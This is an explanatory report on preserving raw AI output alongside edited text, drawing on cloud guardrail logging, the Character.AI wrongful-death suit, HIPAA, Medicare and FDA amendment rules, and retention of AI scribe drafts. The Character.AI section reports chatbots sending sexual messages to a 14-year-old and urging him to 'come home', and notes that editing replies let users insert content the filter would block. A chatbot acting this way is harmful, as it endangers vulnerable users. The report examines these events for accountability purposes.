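# Keeping the original AI output alongside the edited version people see

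## What counts as the original of an AI output, and who changes it?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Chatbots use these models, as do the programs that now draft medical notes and police reports. The text a model writes is often different from the text a person reads. Software may mask a name in it or replace the whole reply with a refusal. A second model may shorten it, a doctor may correct it before it goes into a file, and some apps let the user rewrite it. Most of these changes are harmless and many are improvements, but if only the changed version is kept, nobody can later distinguish what the model wrote from what was changed afterwards.

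Whether to keep the unedited AI text alongside the edited version is partly a legal question and partly a technical one. Hospitals already follow rules about what happens to the earlier entry when they amend a patient's record, and computer scientists have already designed logs that make later tampering detectable. In both cases the earlier entry is easy to identify, but with AI text it takes some work to say what counts as the original.

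In an invented example, a clinic uses an AI system to write instructions for patients. The model drafts "Take 20 mg twice a day." A filter, meaning software that checks replies before they go out, compares the draft with the prescription and changes "twice" to "once". A nurse then reviews the text and adds "Take it with food." The patient reads "Take 20 mg once a day. Take it with food," and cannot tell from the text that a model, a filter and a nurse all contributed to it.

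Raw output is the text a model produced, before any filter, second model or person changed it. In the clinic, that is "Take 20 mg twice a day." Displayed output is the text the reader saw. An edit is any change that software or a person makes, either between raw and displayed output or after display. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the AI product, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, here the clinic.

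### Where the text changes

Changes can begin before the model has finished. A product may have the model write several replies and keep only one. A model may also draft an answer, critique it and revise it. Many current models work through a problem in hidden reasoning, and the user sees at most a summary of it.

Providers document little about what happens to this discarded text. One case comes from Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent access to AI models. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Bedrock's filters (called guardrails) check the customer's request first. If the request fails, Bedrock returns a message that the customer wrote in advance and discards the model's inference, meaning whatever it had computed in reply. AWS does not charge for that inference. Bedrock's log format has one field for a response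 and none for discarded ones.

Users also discard replies when they ask for new ones, and products differ in whether they keep the old ones. GitHub announced in *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) that its chat assistant for programmers would keep earlier messages and answers and let users switch between versions. In Omnifact's chat product, editing a message replaces that turn, removes every later message and generates a new reply, according to Omnifact's *Editing messages*. A copy of the old reply may survive on a server, but it is gone from the user's screen, so the user can't use the conversation to show what the assistant first said.

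AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions a customer can choose for its filter, called a guardrail. The guardrail can block a text and replace it with a set message. It can mask sensitive details, so that a patient's name becomes the tag {NAME}. Or it can leave the text alone and report what it found. None of the three would turn "twice" into "once", as the clinic's filter does. That change is more intrusive than masking because readers can't tell from the text that the dose was rewritten, whereas a tag at least shows them that something is missing.

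A log can record text before or after it is filtered. Bedrock logs requests and replies only if the customer turns logging on, as AWS explains in *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Each entry then has one field for the request and one for the reply. AWS explicitly warns in *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* that masking personally identifiable information (PII) does not affect the log, which always holds the request in its original form.

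Bedrock can mask a name before the request reaches the model. The log then shows a request that the model never received, even though AWS's list of fields describes that log field as the request body sent to the model. Someone trying to work out why the model replied as it did would be reading the wrong prompt.

AWS is less clear about the reply. It describes the field as the response body from the model, which read literally means the raw output. But a guardrail can override a response, and AWS does not specify whether the log records the response before or after the override. Prowler, a company that sells cloud security tools, reports that after a block or a mask, the log still contains both the user's input and the model's response in plain text. Prowler raises this as a privacy risk, but it helps anyone who needs to reconstruct a reply. Since this is one vendor's observation, a clinic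 that plans to rely on the log should send a test request that triggers the filter on the reply and check what the log entry contains.

Bedrock also lets customers recover masked text. When a guardrail finds sensitive text, it returns the original value to the customer's application in a field that AWS deliberately leaves unmasked. An application that saves this value with the masked reply can in principle reconstruct the raw output. The filter also skips some text. AWS notes that if the model passes a patient's email address to another program, such as one that writes a file, the address isn't masked. The clinic's file can therefore contain the full address even when the patient's screen shows only a tag.

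UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, has a product that uses a large language model (LLM) to extract data from documents. The product's audit log keeps what UiPath's *Auditing LLM interactions* calls the raw response. Entries stay visible for 60 days, though customers can export them to keep them longer, and administrators can turn off the saving of inputs and outputs. The log also omits pre-processing and post-processing, the steps before and after extraction. If the clinic had a log like this and its filter ran as a post-processing step, the log would contain "twice a day" but wouldn't show that the filter had changed it to "once".

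A setting elsewhere in Bedrock comes closer to keeping both versions. According to AWS's *SensitiveDataConfiguration*, customers get one unredacted output file if they choose only to detect sensitive data, and two output files if they choose to detect and redact it. So a product can routinely keep a pair of texts, at least where the only edit is a mask.

Filters usually act before anyone reads the text, but some act after it has appeared. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and by default it releases each chunk of a reply only after the filter has passed it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes a faster mode, in which the text goes out immediately and the filter checks it afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, and it tells developers to build in a way of removing text that is already on the screen.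 In its sample reply to a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the words stream out one at a time before the copyright filter flags a stretch of roughly 1,000 characters and stops the reply.

Text that appears and then vanishes is still displayed output, since the reader saw it. If the clinic streamed its instructions this way and the dose filter ran late, the patient would have briefly seen "twice a day" and might have remembered it. The customer's own application removes the text, and whoever wrote that application decides whether any trace remains.

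The model's log doesn't include the nurse's edit because she makes it in another system. A Bedrock entry holds the time of the call, the model's name, the account that made the request, and the text of the request and reply. It has no place for what a person later does with the reply in the clinic's record system. If that system saves only the finished text, the record doesn't distinguish her sentence from the model's. An ordinary save does this, even when no one has bad intentions.

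The user is the last party who can change the output. Most chatbots let people edit their own messages, but some companion apps, where users talk to invented characters, also let them edit the character's replies. One such app's *Chat Menu Guide* tells users that they can modify a character's response directly and that the edited version will carry over into the rest of the conversation. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so if a user rewrites reply nine, reply ten is still the model's raw output, but it is also partly the user's doing. Anyone who keeps reply ten therefore also needs the edit to reply nine to interpret it correctly.

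### Three candidates for "the original"

"Raw output" has seemed clear so far because the clinic's model wrote one sentence and stopped. Suppose instead it wrote a complete draft, "Take 20 mg three times a day," checked it, and changed "three times" to "twice" before handing it over. The filter then changed "twice" to "once," as before. The question of which version is the original now has at least three defensible answers.

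One could count every token the model generated as the original. The original would then include "three times a day", the check, the revision and any reasoning in between, along with candidates the system discarded. This is the best file for an engineer who wants to know how the mistake happened, because it keeps everything the model wrote. But it does not mark which of these texts the model put forward as its answer. A lawyer could quote "three times a day" as the AI's advice, although the model had dropped it and no patient or nurse ever saw it. The file is also long and may contain private details that were not in the reply. The clinic may be unable to get it at all if the provider shows customers only a summary of the reasoning.

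The original could be the first complete draft. People already know what a draft is from office work, and California defines "first draft" in its law on AI-written police reports. In the clinic example, the first draft is the version that says "three times a day". Keeping it shows where the text started, which matters if the worry is that a first version anchors everyone who works on it afterwards. But in this example, that means keeping a version the system had rejected and losing the one the filter received. This definition also doesn't work when a system writes five candidates side by side, because none is first. In a product with several steps, the earliest complete text might be a working summary that the model wrote for its own later use.

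The remaining candidate is the last text before an outside change, here "Take 20 mg twice a day." It separates what the model wrote from what something or someone else changed. It leaves out the abandoned drafts, so an engineer would learn that the model got the dose wrong but little about why. It also depends heavily on what counts as outside. A provider that sells the model and the filter as one product might call the filter part of the system. The original would then read "once a day", and the file would not show the model's error.

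Here, raw output means the last text before anything outside the model changes it. Every filter counts as outside, whoever owns it, and so does every second model. When one model drafts and another summarises, there are therefore two raw outputs. This distinction matters for records such as UiPath's audit log, where a single entry can cover several requests to a language model, and the raw response it keeps is the one for the extraction step.

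This choice suits questions about who changed what, because it specifies the text before and after every handover. It is the wrong choice for some other purposes, such as explaining why a model behaved as it did, which requires more of the tokens.

### The Character.AI dispute

A lawsuit in Florida shows why the difference can matter. Character.AI is an app on which people chat with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations, some of them sexual, with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, her lawyers call it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

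Part of the company's public answer was that Setzer had written the most sexually graphic replies himself. CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* includes a statement from Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety. He said that the company had looked into the chats and found several replies that Setzer had reworded "to make them explicit." The CBS page shows no date, but the statement dates from late October 2024, since PhilSTAR Life's *Mother sues AI chatbot maker over teen son's death* (2024), published on 25 October, already quotes Garcia's interview with CBS.

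Ruoti's claim covered only the explicit replies, not the final exchange, also in the CBS report, in which the chatbot asked the boy to "come home". Garcia (2025) gave a different account of the explicit messages in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, offering a Senate subcommittee examples of sexual messages that she said her son had received from chatbots. She and Ruoti may not have been referring to the same messages. If they were, one of them was wrong about who wrote the words, and a transcript of what was on the screen would not show which.

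Character.AI put an "edited" label on replies that a user had altered, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), an NPR story about a separate case brought by two Texas families. The lawyers in that case relied on the label when they said that none of the chat logs they cited had been edited. If the label is reliable, its absence is enough to support that statement. But when a reply does carry the label, readers can't see what the model originally wrote. A user who fixed a typo and a user who replaced an innocent sentence with a sexual one would leave the same label. To test Ruoti's claim, an outsider would need the raw output of each edited reply alongside the version that replaced it.

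*Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reports that the company later barred minors from editing the chatbots' replies, and describes the feature as a way for users to add content that the service might otherwise block. A user's edit could therefore undo an edit made by the filter. A company that kept only the final conversation could not tell whether explicit text came from a filter failure or a teenager's edit.

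Garcia told the senators in September 2025 that her lawyers had read what her son wrote in the minutes before his death, but that she had not been allowed to because the company claimed those messages were trade secrets.

No court ruled on who had written what. In May 2025 the judge let much of the case go forward, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to a "mediated settlement in principle", according to the filing quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The deal also covered suits from Colorado, New York and Texas. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the matter, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms, and Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI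 agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. Ruoti's 2024 statement therefore remains a company's account of its investigation into its own product. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection and said that it would try to sell the business, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, which leaves open who will end up with the logs.

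### What an original is good for

People want an original for four fairly different reasons, and they do not all need the same text.

The most obvious reason to keep the raw output is to assign responsibility. Suppose the clinic's patient gets worse and the family asks who got the dose wrong. If the doctor prescribed the drug twice a day, the filter spoiled a correct instruction. If the doctor prescribed it once a day, the filter caught the model's mistake, and the cause of the illness lies elsewhere. The patient's copy reads the same in both cases. The prescription would show whether that copy was wrong, but only the raw output, together with a note of what the filter changed, shows where the error came in. These records don't settle who is to blame. A clinic may hold that a nurse who approves a text answers for all of it, whoever drafted it, and then who wrote "once" matters less than whether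 she had a fair chance to check it.

Comparing the raw output with the displayed output reveals the model's mistakes before they harm anyone. Suppose the clinic's filter corrects a dose every day. Staff who see only the corrected output will conclude that the model is good with prescriptions, and they will learn otherwise only when the filter fails or someone switches it off. The filter will make mistakes too, and the same comparison reveals them. AWS, for example, describes its own sensitive-information filter as probabilistic and dependent on context, so it can be expected to mask some words it should have left alone and miss some it should have masked.

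To correct the system, an engineer needs the request and the reply, and preferably the discarded drafts. The reply shows that the model wrote "twice", but the drafts show that it changed "three times" to "twice" while checking itself, which suggests that the check is worth improving. The nurse's edits are useful too. If nurses keep adding "Take it with food" to instructions for the same drug, the clinic can put that into the model's instructions so that nurses don't have to add it. The clinic should not treat displayed output as though the model had written it, because a developer who trained or graded the model on the finished texts would be giving it credit for the work of the filter and the nurse.

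The fourth use is defending the innocent party, and who that is depends on the case. It may be the nurse, if someone accuses her of changing a dose when she only added a line about food. It may also be a company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is being sued over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old. It replied that the family's complaint quoted parts of his chats that "require more context", and it submitted that material to the court under seal. According to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*, the company says in its filing that the chatbot pointed Raine towards help more than 100 times. Whether or not that argument succeeds, OpenAI could make it because it had the chats. A user accused of writing a chatbot's lines is in a weaker position, because the company may hold the evidence. If Setzer wrote none of the explicit messages, the best proof would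 be the replies as the model first produced them, and those would be on Character.AI's servers, if the company kept them.

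## What does health records law require when a record is amended?

American hospitals, clinics and health insurers must follow section 164.526 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) when a patient tells them that something in a record is wrong. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued this rule in 2000 as part of the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. In the commentary published with the rule in the Federal Register (2000), the government's official journal, HHS said that a clinic may delete the old entry if other law allows it. People often believe that the rule forbids this, which would make it a ready-made model for keeping raw AI output. Other American health care rules do require keeping the original, but each applies to a narrower group.

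### The request and the decision

Suppose the "twice a day" dose from the invented clinic ended up in the patient's file. She takes the drug once a day and asks the clinic to change the entry. Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), she can make this request for as long as the clinic keeps the entry in its designated record set, the records it uses to make decisions about patients. The clinic may require the request to be in writing and give a reason, if it told patients so in advance.

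While HHS was drafting the rule, some commenters wanted to exempt information more than two years old. HHS refused, explaining in the Federal Register that patients must be able to challenge information for as long as it exists and is used to make decisions about them. Other commenters worried that patients would rewrite their own files. HHS answered that a patient can ask for a change, but the clinic decides whether to make it.

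The clinic has 60 days to act. It can extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it writes to the patient within the first 60 days with the reason for the delay and the date by which it will finish. This deadline is separate from the one for giving patients copies of their records, which HHS has just changed. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that patients will get copies within 15 days instead of 30, and *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives 19 July 2027 as the compliance date. A clinic writing its amendment procedure should still check the 60 days against the revised text.

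The clinic may refuse a patient's request to amend an entry on four grounds: the entry is already accurate and complete, it is outside the designated record set, the patient has no right to inspect it, or someone else created it. In the last case, the patient should normally go to whoever wrote the entry, but HHS added an exception for patients who can't do that. For example, if the entry came from a hospital that has since closed, the clinic must consider the request as if the entry were its own.

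HHS wrote that "perfect records are not required" and asked only for reasonable accuracy and completeness. It also intended the right to amend to affect what a record contains, without reopening the decisions or events the record describes. For example, a patient can't use an amendment request to overturn an insurer's refusal to pay. Similarly, if the doctor wrote the dose entry as "patient reports taking 20 mg twice a day" and the patient did say that, the clinic could argue that the entry accurately records the conversation, even though she misspoke.

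### If the clinic agrees

Once a clinic accepts a request to amend a record, it must at least identify the affected records and either append the amendment to them or link them to it. The clinic doesn't have to declare the old entry wrong. HHS noted that a clinic may amend a record it still believes is accurate, so later readers can't assume that an amendment is an admission of error.

The clinic must then tell the patient that it has accepted the change and ask her who else needs it. With her agreement, it must make reasonable efforts to inform the people she names. It must do the same for anyone it knows has the old information and may have relied on it, or may later rely on it, to her detriment. In this case, that could be a hospital about to admit her. Some commenters found this requirement too burdensome, and one wanted HHS to drop it. HHS kept it because the effects of wrong medical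 information "can be devastating".

A hospital that hears of the amendment from the clinic must also amend its own copy. The clinic's contracts with companies that hold records on its behalf, which HIPAA calls business associates, must require them to incorporate amendments. A software company that stores patient files for the clinic therefore has to amend its copy too.

### If the clinic refuses

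If the clinic refuses a patient's request to amend her record, it must send her a written denial in plain language that gives the reason and explains how she can object or complain. She can then submit a statement of disagreement, though the clinic may set a reasonable limit on its length. The clinic may write a rebuttal but must give her a copy. HHS added that requirement after commenters pointed out that patients might otherwise never learn of the rebuttal.

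The clinic has to append or link her request, its denial, her statement and its rebuttal to the disputed entry. Whenever it later sends the entry to someone else, it must also send those documents or an accurate summary of them. If she never wrote a statement, the clinic has to include her request and the denial only if she asked it to. When an electronic format for insurance transactions has no room for these documents, HHS lets the clinic send them separately.

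However, the clinic does not have to notify people who received the entry before the dispute. Commenters called this inconsistent, because a clinic that accepts a request does have to contact earlier recipients. HHS replied that a clinic that accepts a request usually knows the information is wrong or incomplete, whereas one that refuses believes the information is right, and in that case the burden of contacting everyone outweighs the benefit. That is reasonable if clinics mostly refuse for good reasons. But if a clinic refuses wrongly, the people who already have the faulty entry are the most likely to act on it.

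If a clinic ignores any of these steps, the patient can complain to the clinic or to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department can impose fines.

### Deleting the old entry

The rule guarantees a fuller file when a request to amend a record is refused than when it is accepted. The disputed entry normally stays in place after a refusal, with up to four documents attached, but it may not be kept if the request is accepted.

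HHS reached this position after a dispute over its draft, which included a right to "amend or correct" a record. Many commenters objected that "correct" implied deletion and would let clinics remove parts of a file at their discretion. They wanted HHS to require "appendment" so that later doctors could see both versions and the original would be available if a case went to court.

HHS did only part of what commenters asked. It removed the word "correct" to make clear that the rule does not require anyone to delete information, but it did not prohibit deletion. It explained in the Federal Register that clinics may expunge information if that is consistent with other applicable law and their own record-keeping practices.

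HHS gives the example of an X-ray filed in the wrong patient's record. The clinic may leave the X-ray in place, mark it as misfiled and note where to find the correct one. Or, if other law allows, it may replace the X-ray with the correct one. HHS intended the word "amendment" to cover both. There is a real case for removal, because as long as the X-ray stays, a hurried doctor may mistake it for the patient's own, and anyone who receives a copy of the file also receives a stranger's medical image.

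The rule also leaves it to the clinic whether to date or sign an amendment. Some commenters suggested that amendments should be dated, and some also wanted the doctor's signature, but HHS called this an unnecessary burden. So a clinic can accept a change, delete the old entry where other law permits, leave the new one unsigned and undated, and still comply with this section.

The common belief probably comes from professional guidance, which has long been stricter. HHS quoted some of it with approval, including a 1998 recommendation from two bodies that accredit health organisations: "Amending records does not erase the original information." Many institutions have similar policies. The University of Texas System requires staff to note the time and date of a correction and forbids changes that make the original entry unreadable, except that staff may move misfiled information to the right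 patient's file. The policy lists section 164.526 and the HHS commentary as its references, so an employee who learned the law from it could easily mistake the ban on unreadable originals for federal law.

### Where a duty to keep the original comes from

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has the most explicit requirement. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme, and its contractors review claims by checking bills against doctors' records. Under the current version of the requirement, in CMS's *Signature Requirements* (2015), a record that contains a change must clearly and permanently mark the change, give its date and author, and clearly identify all the original content, "without deletion".

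CMS's *Update for Amendments, Corrections and Delayed Entries in Medical Documentation* (2012) describes the usual way to amend a paper record. The doctor draws a single line through the old words, so they remain readable, then signs and dates the revision. An electronic system needs a reliable way to show the original content, the modified content, and who made each modification and when.

CMS addresses these instructions to its contractors, so the instructions affect doctors through payment decisions. If a doctor submits a record with an unsigned, undated note in the margin, the contractor has to ignore the note, even if the claim then fails. A contractor that suspects fraud must refer the case to a contractor that handles fraud, and may consider involving the CMS regional office and the state. This part of the manual doesn't make deletion an offence in itself, and it doesn't affect records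 that no Medicare reviewer will ever ask for.

The only change CMS made in the 2015 revision was to accept initials on paper amendments, as long as something in the record connects them to a name. Contractors had been rejecting many amendments because the doctor had initialled them instead of signing. CGS Medicare (2025), one of the contractors, was still referring doctors to these principles in December 2025. If a doctor discovers a missing signature after a contractor has asked for the record, CGS warns against signing it then. The doctor should instead file a separate statement confirming that the entry is theirs, so that the record still shows that nobody signed it at the time.

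Drug and device companies work under a different rule, 21 CFR 11.10(e), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. It covers electronic records that the FDA's other rules require, such as manufacturing records and data from drug trials. An ordinary clinic's patient notes don't fall under it just because they are on a computer. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

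This is stricter than the Medicare instructions in one respect, because the computer supplies the date. A doctor who dates a strike-through by hand can write the wrong date, by mistake or on purpose. The section sets no penalty of its own, but the FDA can cite a failure to comply after an inspection or in a warning letter. If a company can't show how its trial data changed, the agency may also stop trusting the data.

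State law is the weakest support for the idea that originals must be kept, at least on the evidence people usually cite. The clearest example in the HHS commentary was a Hawaii law that let patients ask a health care provider to append information, provided that this "does not erase or obliterate any of the original information". The law never took effect. Hawaii State Legislature's *Privacy of Health Care Information* records that legislators passed the chapter in 1999 and repealed it on 30 June 2001, the day before it was due to take effect.

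The other state laws in that commentary offer less support for keeping the original. The Montana provision, as HHS quoted it, let a patient ask a provider to "correct or amend" a record but did not cover what happens to the old entry. Connecticut, Georgia and Maine gave people a right to ask insurers for correction, amendment or deletion, which weighs against a duty to keep the original. The commentary describes the law as of 2000. States can also protect originals indirectly by requiring clinics to keep records for a number of years, and HHS made its permission to delete subject to such retention laws. The records covered and the consequences for clinics that break these laws vary by state.

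The last American source of requirements is a federal office known as ONC, which certifies software for keeping health records. Its criteria include one for amendments, one for "auditable events and tamper-resistance" and one for audit reports. Certification is voluntary for developers, as ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) notes, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A developer that fails the criteria therefore risks losing its certification and those customers. The criteria test what a product can do, but they don't make a hospital use the amendment function every time somebody changes a note.

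In December 2025 the office proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists these three criteria among them, along with ten others on privacy and security. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 cut 14 and revised seven. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) says that every privacy and security requirement survived, which would include these three. Gayed writes for investors, so a hospital buying software should confirm this in the rule itself. Either way, the proposal shows that an agency can try to drop this support as a deregulatory saving without changing section 164.526.

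### England

England has no close equivalent of section 164.526. Patients there use the UK General Data Protection Regulation, which covers all kinds of personal data. Article 16 gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. The hospital or surgery normally has one month to respond, and can take up to two more if the request is complex. If it changes the data, it must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It doesn't need the patient's agreement to do this, as it would under the American rule.

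UK and US law treat deletion more similarly than their wording suggests. The UK regulation requires organisations to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, so in principle it allows erasure. The separate right to demand erasure has exceptions for health care and legal claims. As in the United States, the general privacy law does not itself require a doctor to keep a superseded entry readable. That expectation comes from the record-keeping standards of the health service and the professions.

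### The parts of the norm

People in health care tend to describe the requirements for amending a record as a single principle, "never erase, always append." That principle has at least six parts, and none of the three federal rules that deal most directly with changes to a record contains all of them.

| Part | Privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.526 | Medicare manual | FDA rule, 21 CFR 11.10(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
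| Link between old and new entry | Yes | In effect, since both must be identifiable | Through the audit trail |
| Old entry stays readable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Author of the change | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Date of the change | No | Yes | Yes, with the time |
| Notice to people who relied on the old entry | Yes, after acceptance | No | No |
| Patient's right to dissent | Yes, after refusal | No | No |

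The privacy rule is strong on who hears about a change and what a patient can do if the clinic refuses to make one, which the Medicare and FDA rules don't address. It is weaker than they are on preserving the original content. HHS wrote it so that patients could get errors out of circulation. Medicare reviewers and FDA inspectors need to know whether they can trust a document that somebody else has given them, so they need to see what it contained before the change. The patient's opinion of it isn't relevant to them.

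The link from an old entry to its correction protects the next reader. If the wrong dose is on page 3 of a file and the correction is on page 40, a doctor who stops at page 3 will prescribe the wrong dose. Keeping the old entry readable helps anyone who has already acted on it. Suppose a hospital nurse gave a patient two doses a day, following the clinic's record. If the clinic then overwrites "twice" with "once", the nurse appears to have ignored the record. But keeping the old entry readable without linking it to its correction is dangerous, because somebody may follow it.

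The author's name helps a reader decide how much weight to give a change and whom to ask about it. A new dose entered by the doctor who prescribed the drug deserves more weight than one entered by a clerk tidying the file. The date matters most when something has gone wrong. An honest correction and a cover-up can have the same wording and may differ only in whether they were written before the patient fell ill or after her lawyer got in touch. HHS judged in 2000 that dates and signatures were not worth the burden. That was easier to defend when many clinics kept paper files. Software can now add the time and the user's name to every change with almost no effort, so the burden is a much weaker reason to leave them out.

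The clinic must notify others of an amendment because records get copied. Once it has sent the wrong dose to a hospital and an insurer, changing its own file corrects only one of the three copies. The clinic can only notify the recipients it knows about, so HHS also relies on the patient to name others who have the record.

The right to dissent addresses a conflict of interest, because the clinic judges complaints about its own record and the patient cannot overrule its decision. Her statement of disagreement at least ensures that later readers see that the entry is disputed, and why. It is also the only part of the norm that helps when nobody can establish which version is true.

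A clinic can drop one of the parts and keep the rest. It has good reason not to keep the misfiled X-ray readable, because the image belongs to another patient. It can remove the X-ray, leave a signed and dated note that it removed an image filed there by mistake, and warn any doctor who has already looked at it. Later readers won't see the X-ray, but they will know who removed it and when.

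## Do these rules reach the drafts that AI scribes write?

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. About 30% of doctors in the United States use one, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she takes 20 mg of a drug once a day. The scribe writes "twice a day" in its draft, and the doctor changes it to "once" before signing the note. The chart is then correct, but it has no trace of the mistake. The amendment rules don't usually require the chart to show it, because they apply to entries in a record, and hospitals generally don't count the draft as an entry until a clinician signs it.

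### From the conversation to the signed note

*Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* describes how clinicians who treat children used a scribe made by Abridge. Once the family agrees, the clinician records the visit on a smartphone, which sends the audio to a cloud server. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and a large language model writes a draft note from the transcript. The draft is much shorter than the transcript because the model selects what seems medically important. The clinician then reviews and edits the draft. At UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, only the clinician can open the draft before editing it.

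One visit produces audio, a transcript, a draft and a signed note, and each helps to find a different kind of mistake. If the draft has the wrong dose, the transcript shows whether the speech-recognition software misheard the patient or the language model changed a correct word. If the transcript is wrong too, only the audio can show what the patient said. The transcript and the draft are both raw output, since a different model produced each. Doctors who see the patient later normally see only the signed note.

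### Why the signature matters

The HIPAA amendment process starts with a patient's request, but when a doctor corrects a draft, the patient hasn't made a request and has never seen the text. The law firm McDermott says that patients have no right to see or amend drafts of a designated record set. The Medicare instructions also have little bearing on drafts, because doctors normally send Medicare reviewers the signed note, which in this case nobody has amended.

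Regulators outside the United States make much the same distinction. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. Those 13 agree most strongly that the AI's text remains provisional until a clinician has reviewed or approved it. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction" and argues that it moves risk from the software to the clinician, because few of the documents specify how much time or support the clinician should have for checking. Vendors' contracts can also move responsibility to clinicians. Microsoft, which makes the widely used scribe Dragon Copilot, requires clinicians to finalise and sign the documentation in their own names.

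The signature is not a fully reliable boundary between draft and record, because the designated record set depends on what the clinic uses to make decisions. McDermott warns that a recording or transcript may fall within the set, depending on how and when people use it. For example, a busy doctor who knows a recording exists may put off finishing the note, and the transcript may then become part of the set by default. If a colleague uses that transcript to treat the patient in the meantime, the clinic will find it hard to argue that the transcript was only a drafting aid.

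Hospitals can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance whether recordings and draft transcripts belong to the designated record set. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* advises them to state this in their policies. UCSF Health has decided that recordings don't belong to the set, so it refuses to give patients copies. A policy like this is more convincing if the hospital also prevents staff from using the material for care. Ontario's privacy commissioner asks for a technical safeguard of that kind. According to Atiku, the scribe must be able to flag unreviewed content and block its disclosure until somebody has reviewed it.

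### What hospitals and vendors keep

Hospitals publish more about recordings than about drafts. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, its chief AI officer, Paul Lukac, said in the article Oman Observer reprinted. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. CPCMG, a medical group that uses Abridge, deletes both audio and transcripts after 30 days and keeps the final note. In its *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, Penn Medicine says only that it keeps recordings for "a short time".

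UC Davis Health (2025) said in December that recordings disappear within 10 days, but its undated page for patients, *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*, gives 30 days. The hospital may have shortened the period, so a patient who wants the recording is safer assuming she has only 10 days to ask for it.

Microsoft is unusual in stating how long it keeps the draft. Its *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* says that Microsoft keeps audio, transcripts and draft content for up to 90 days, but also that it doesn't retain audio files after processing. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* supports the 90 days for audio, so the most likely explanation is that Microsoft still has the recordings but nurses can't play them back. That second page lists draft clinical notes among the data Microsoft stores, but it doesn't give a separate period for them. Microsoft keeps dictation,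 where a clinician speaks the text of a note aloud, for 180 days so that the software can adapt to the speaker.

| Organisation or product | Audio | Transcript | AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health | 14 days | 14 days | Not stated |
| UCSF Health | Up to 30 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| UC Davis Health | 10 or 30 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| CPCMG | 30 days | 30 days | Not stated |
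| Dragon Copilot for nurses | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days |

Clinicians can lose access to the material before these periods end. A nurse using Dragon Copilot can read the transcript only during the current shift. Once she files a value in the chart, Dragon Copilot no longer shows which part of the conversation it came from. For most of the 90 days, then, Microsoft has evidence that the nurse who signed the entry can't see.

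Sources disagree about whether the draft stays in the patient's record. The New York Times reports Majid Afshar, a doctor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, as saying that only the draft note remains, along with any edits the doctor made. The next sentence of the article says that no raw AI notes should remain on file long term. Hospital and vendor documents clarify what stays. At UCSF Health, the clinician edits the draft before adding it to the record. Microsoft says that only the information a nurse files becomes part of the chart. The edited draft therefore becomes the note, and neither organisation describes keeping an unedited copy beside it.

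In one likely exception, Microsoft lets nurses copy a generated note into the hospital's record system and edit it there. If that system saves versions of unsigned notes, the first one may contain the AI's exact words. A hospital that wants to know whether it has its drafts should check whether its system saves these versions, since the answer may depend on where its staff edit the notes.

### The argument for deleting

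Malpractice insurers have reason to dislike recordings. Byrne (2025), a risk manager writing for the insurer ProAssurance, warns in *Always On* that if a clinic keeps the full audio of a visit, a patient's lawyer will be able to demand it. The recording might, for example, include a mention of chest pain that the note omits. Byrne argues that even a seemingly minor mismatch could undermine trust in the whole medical record and suggest that the doctor didn't properly check the AI's note. The doctor might then lose a case they could otherwise have defended.

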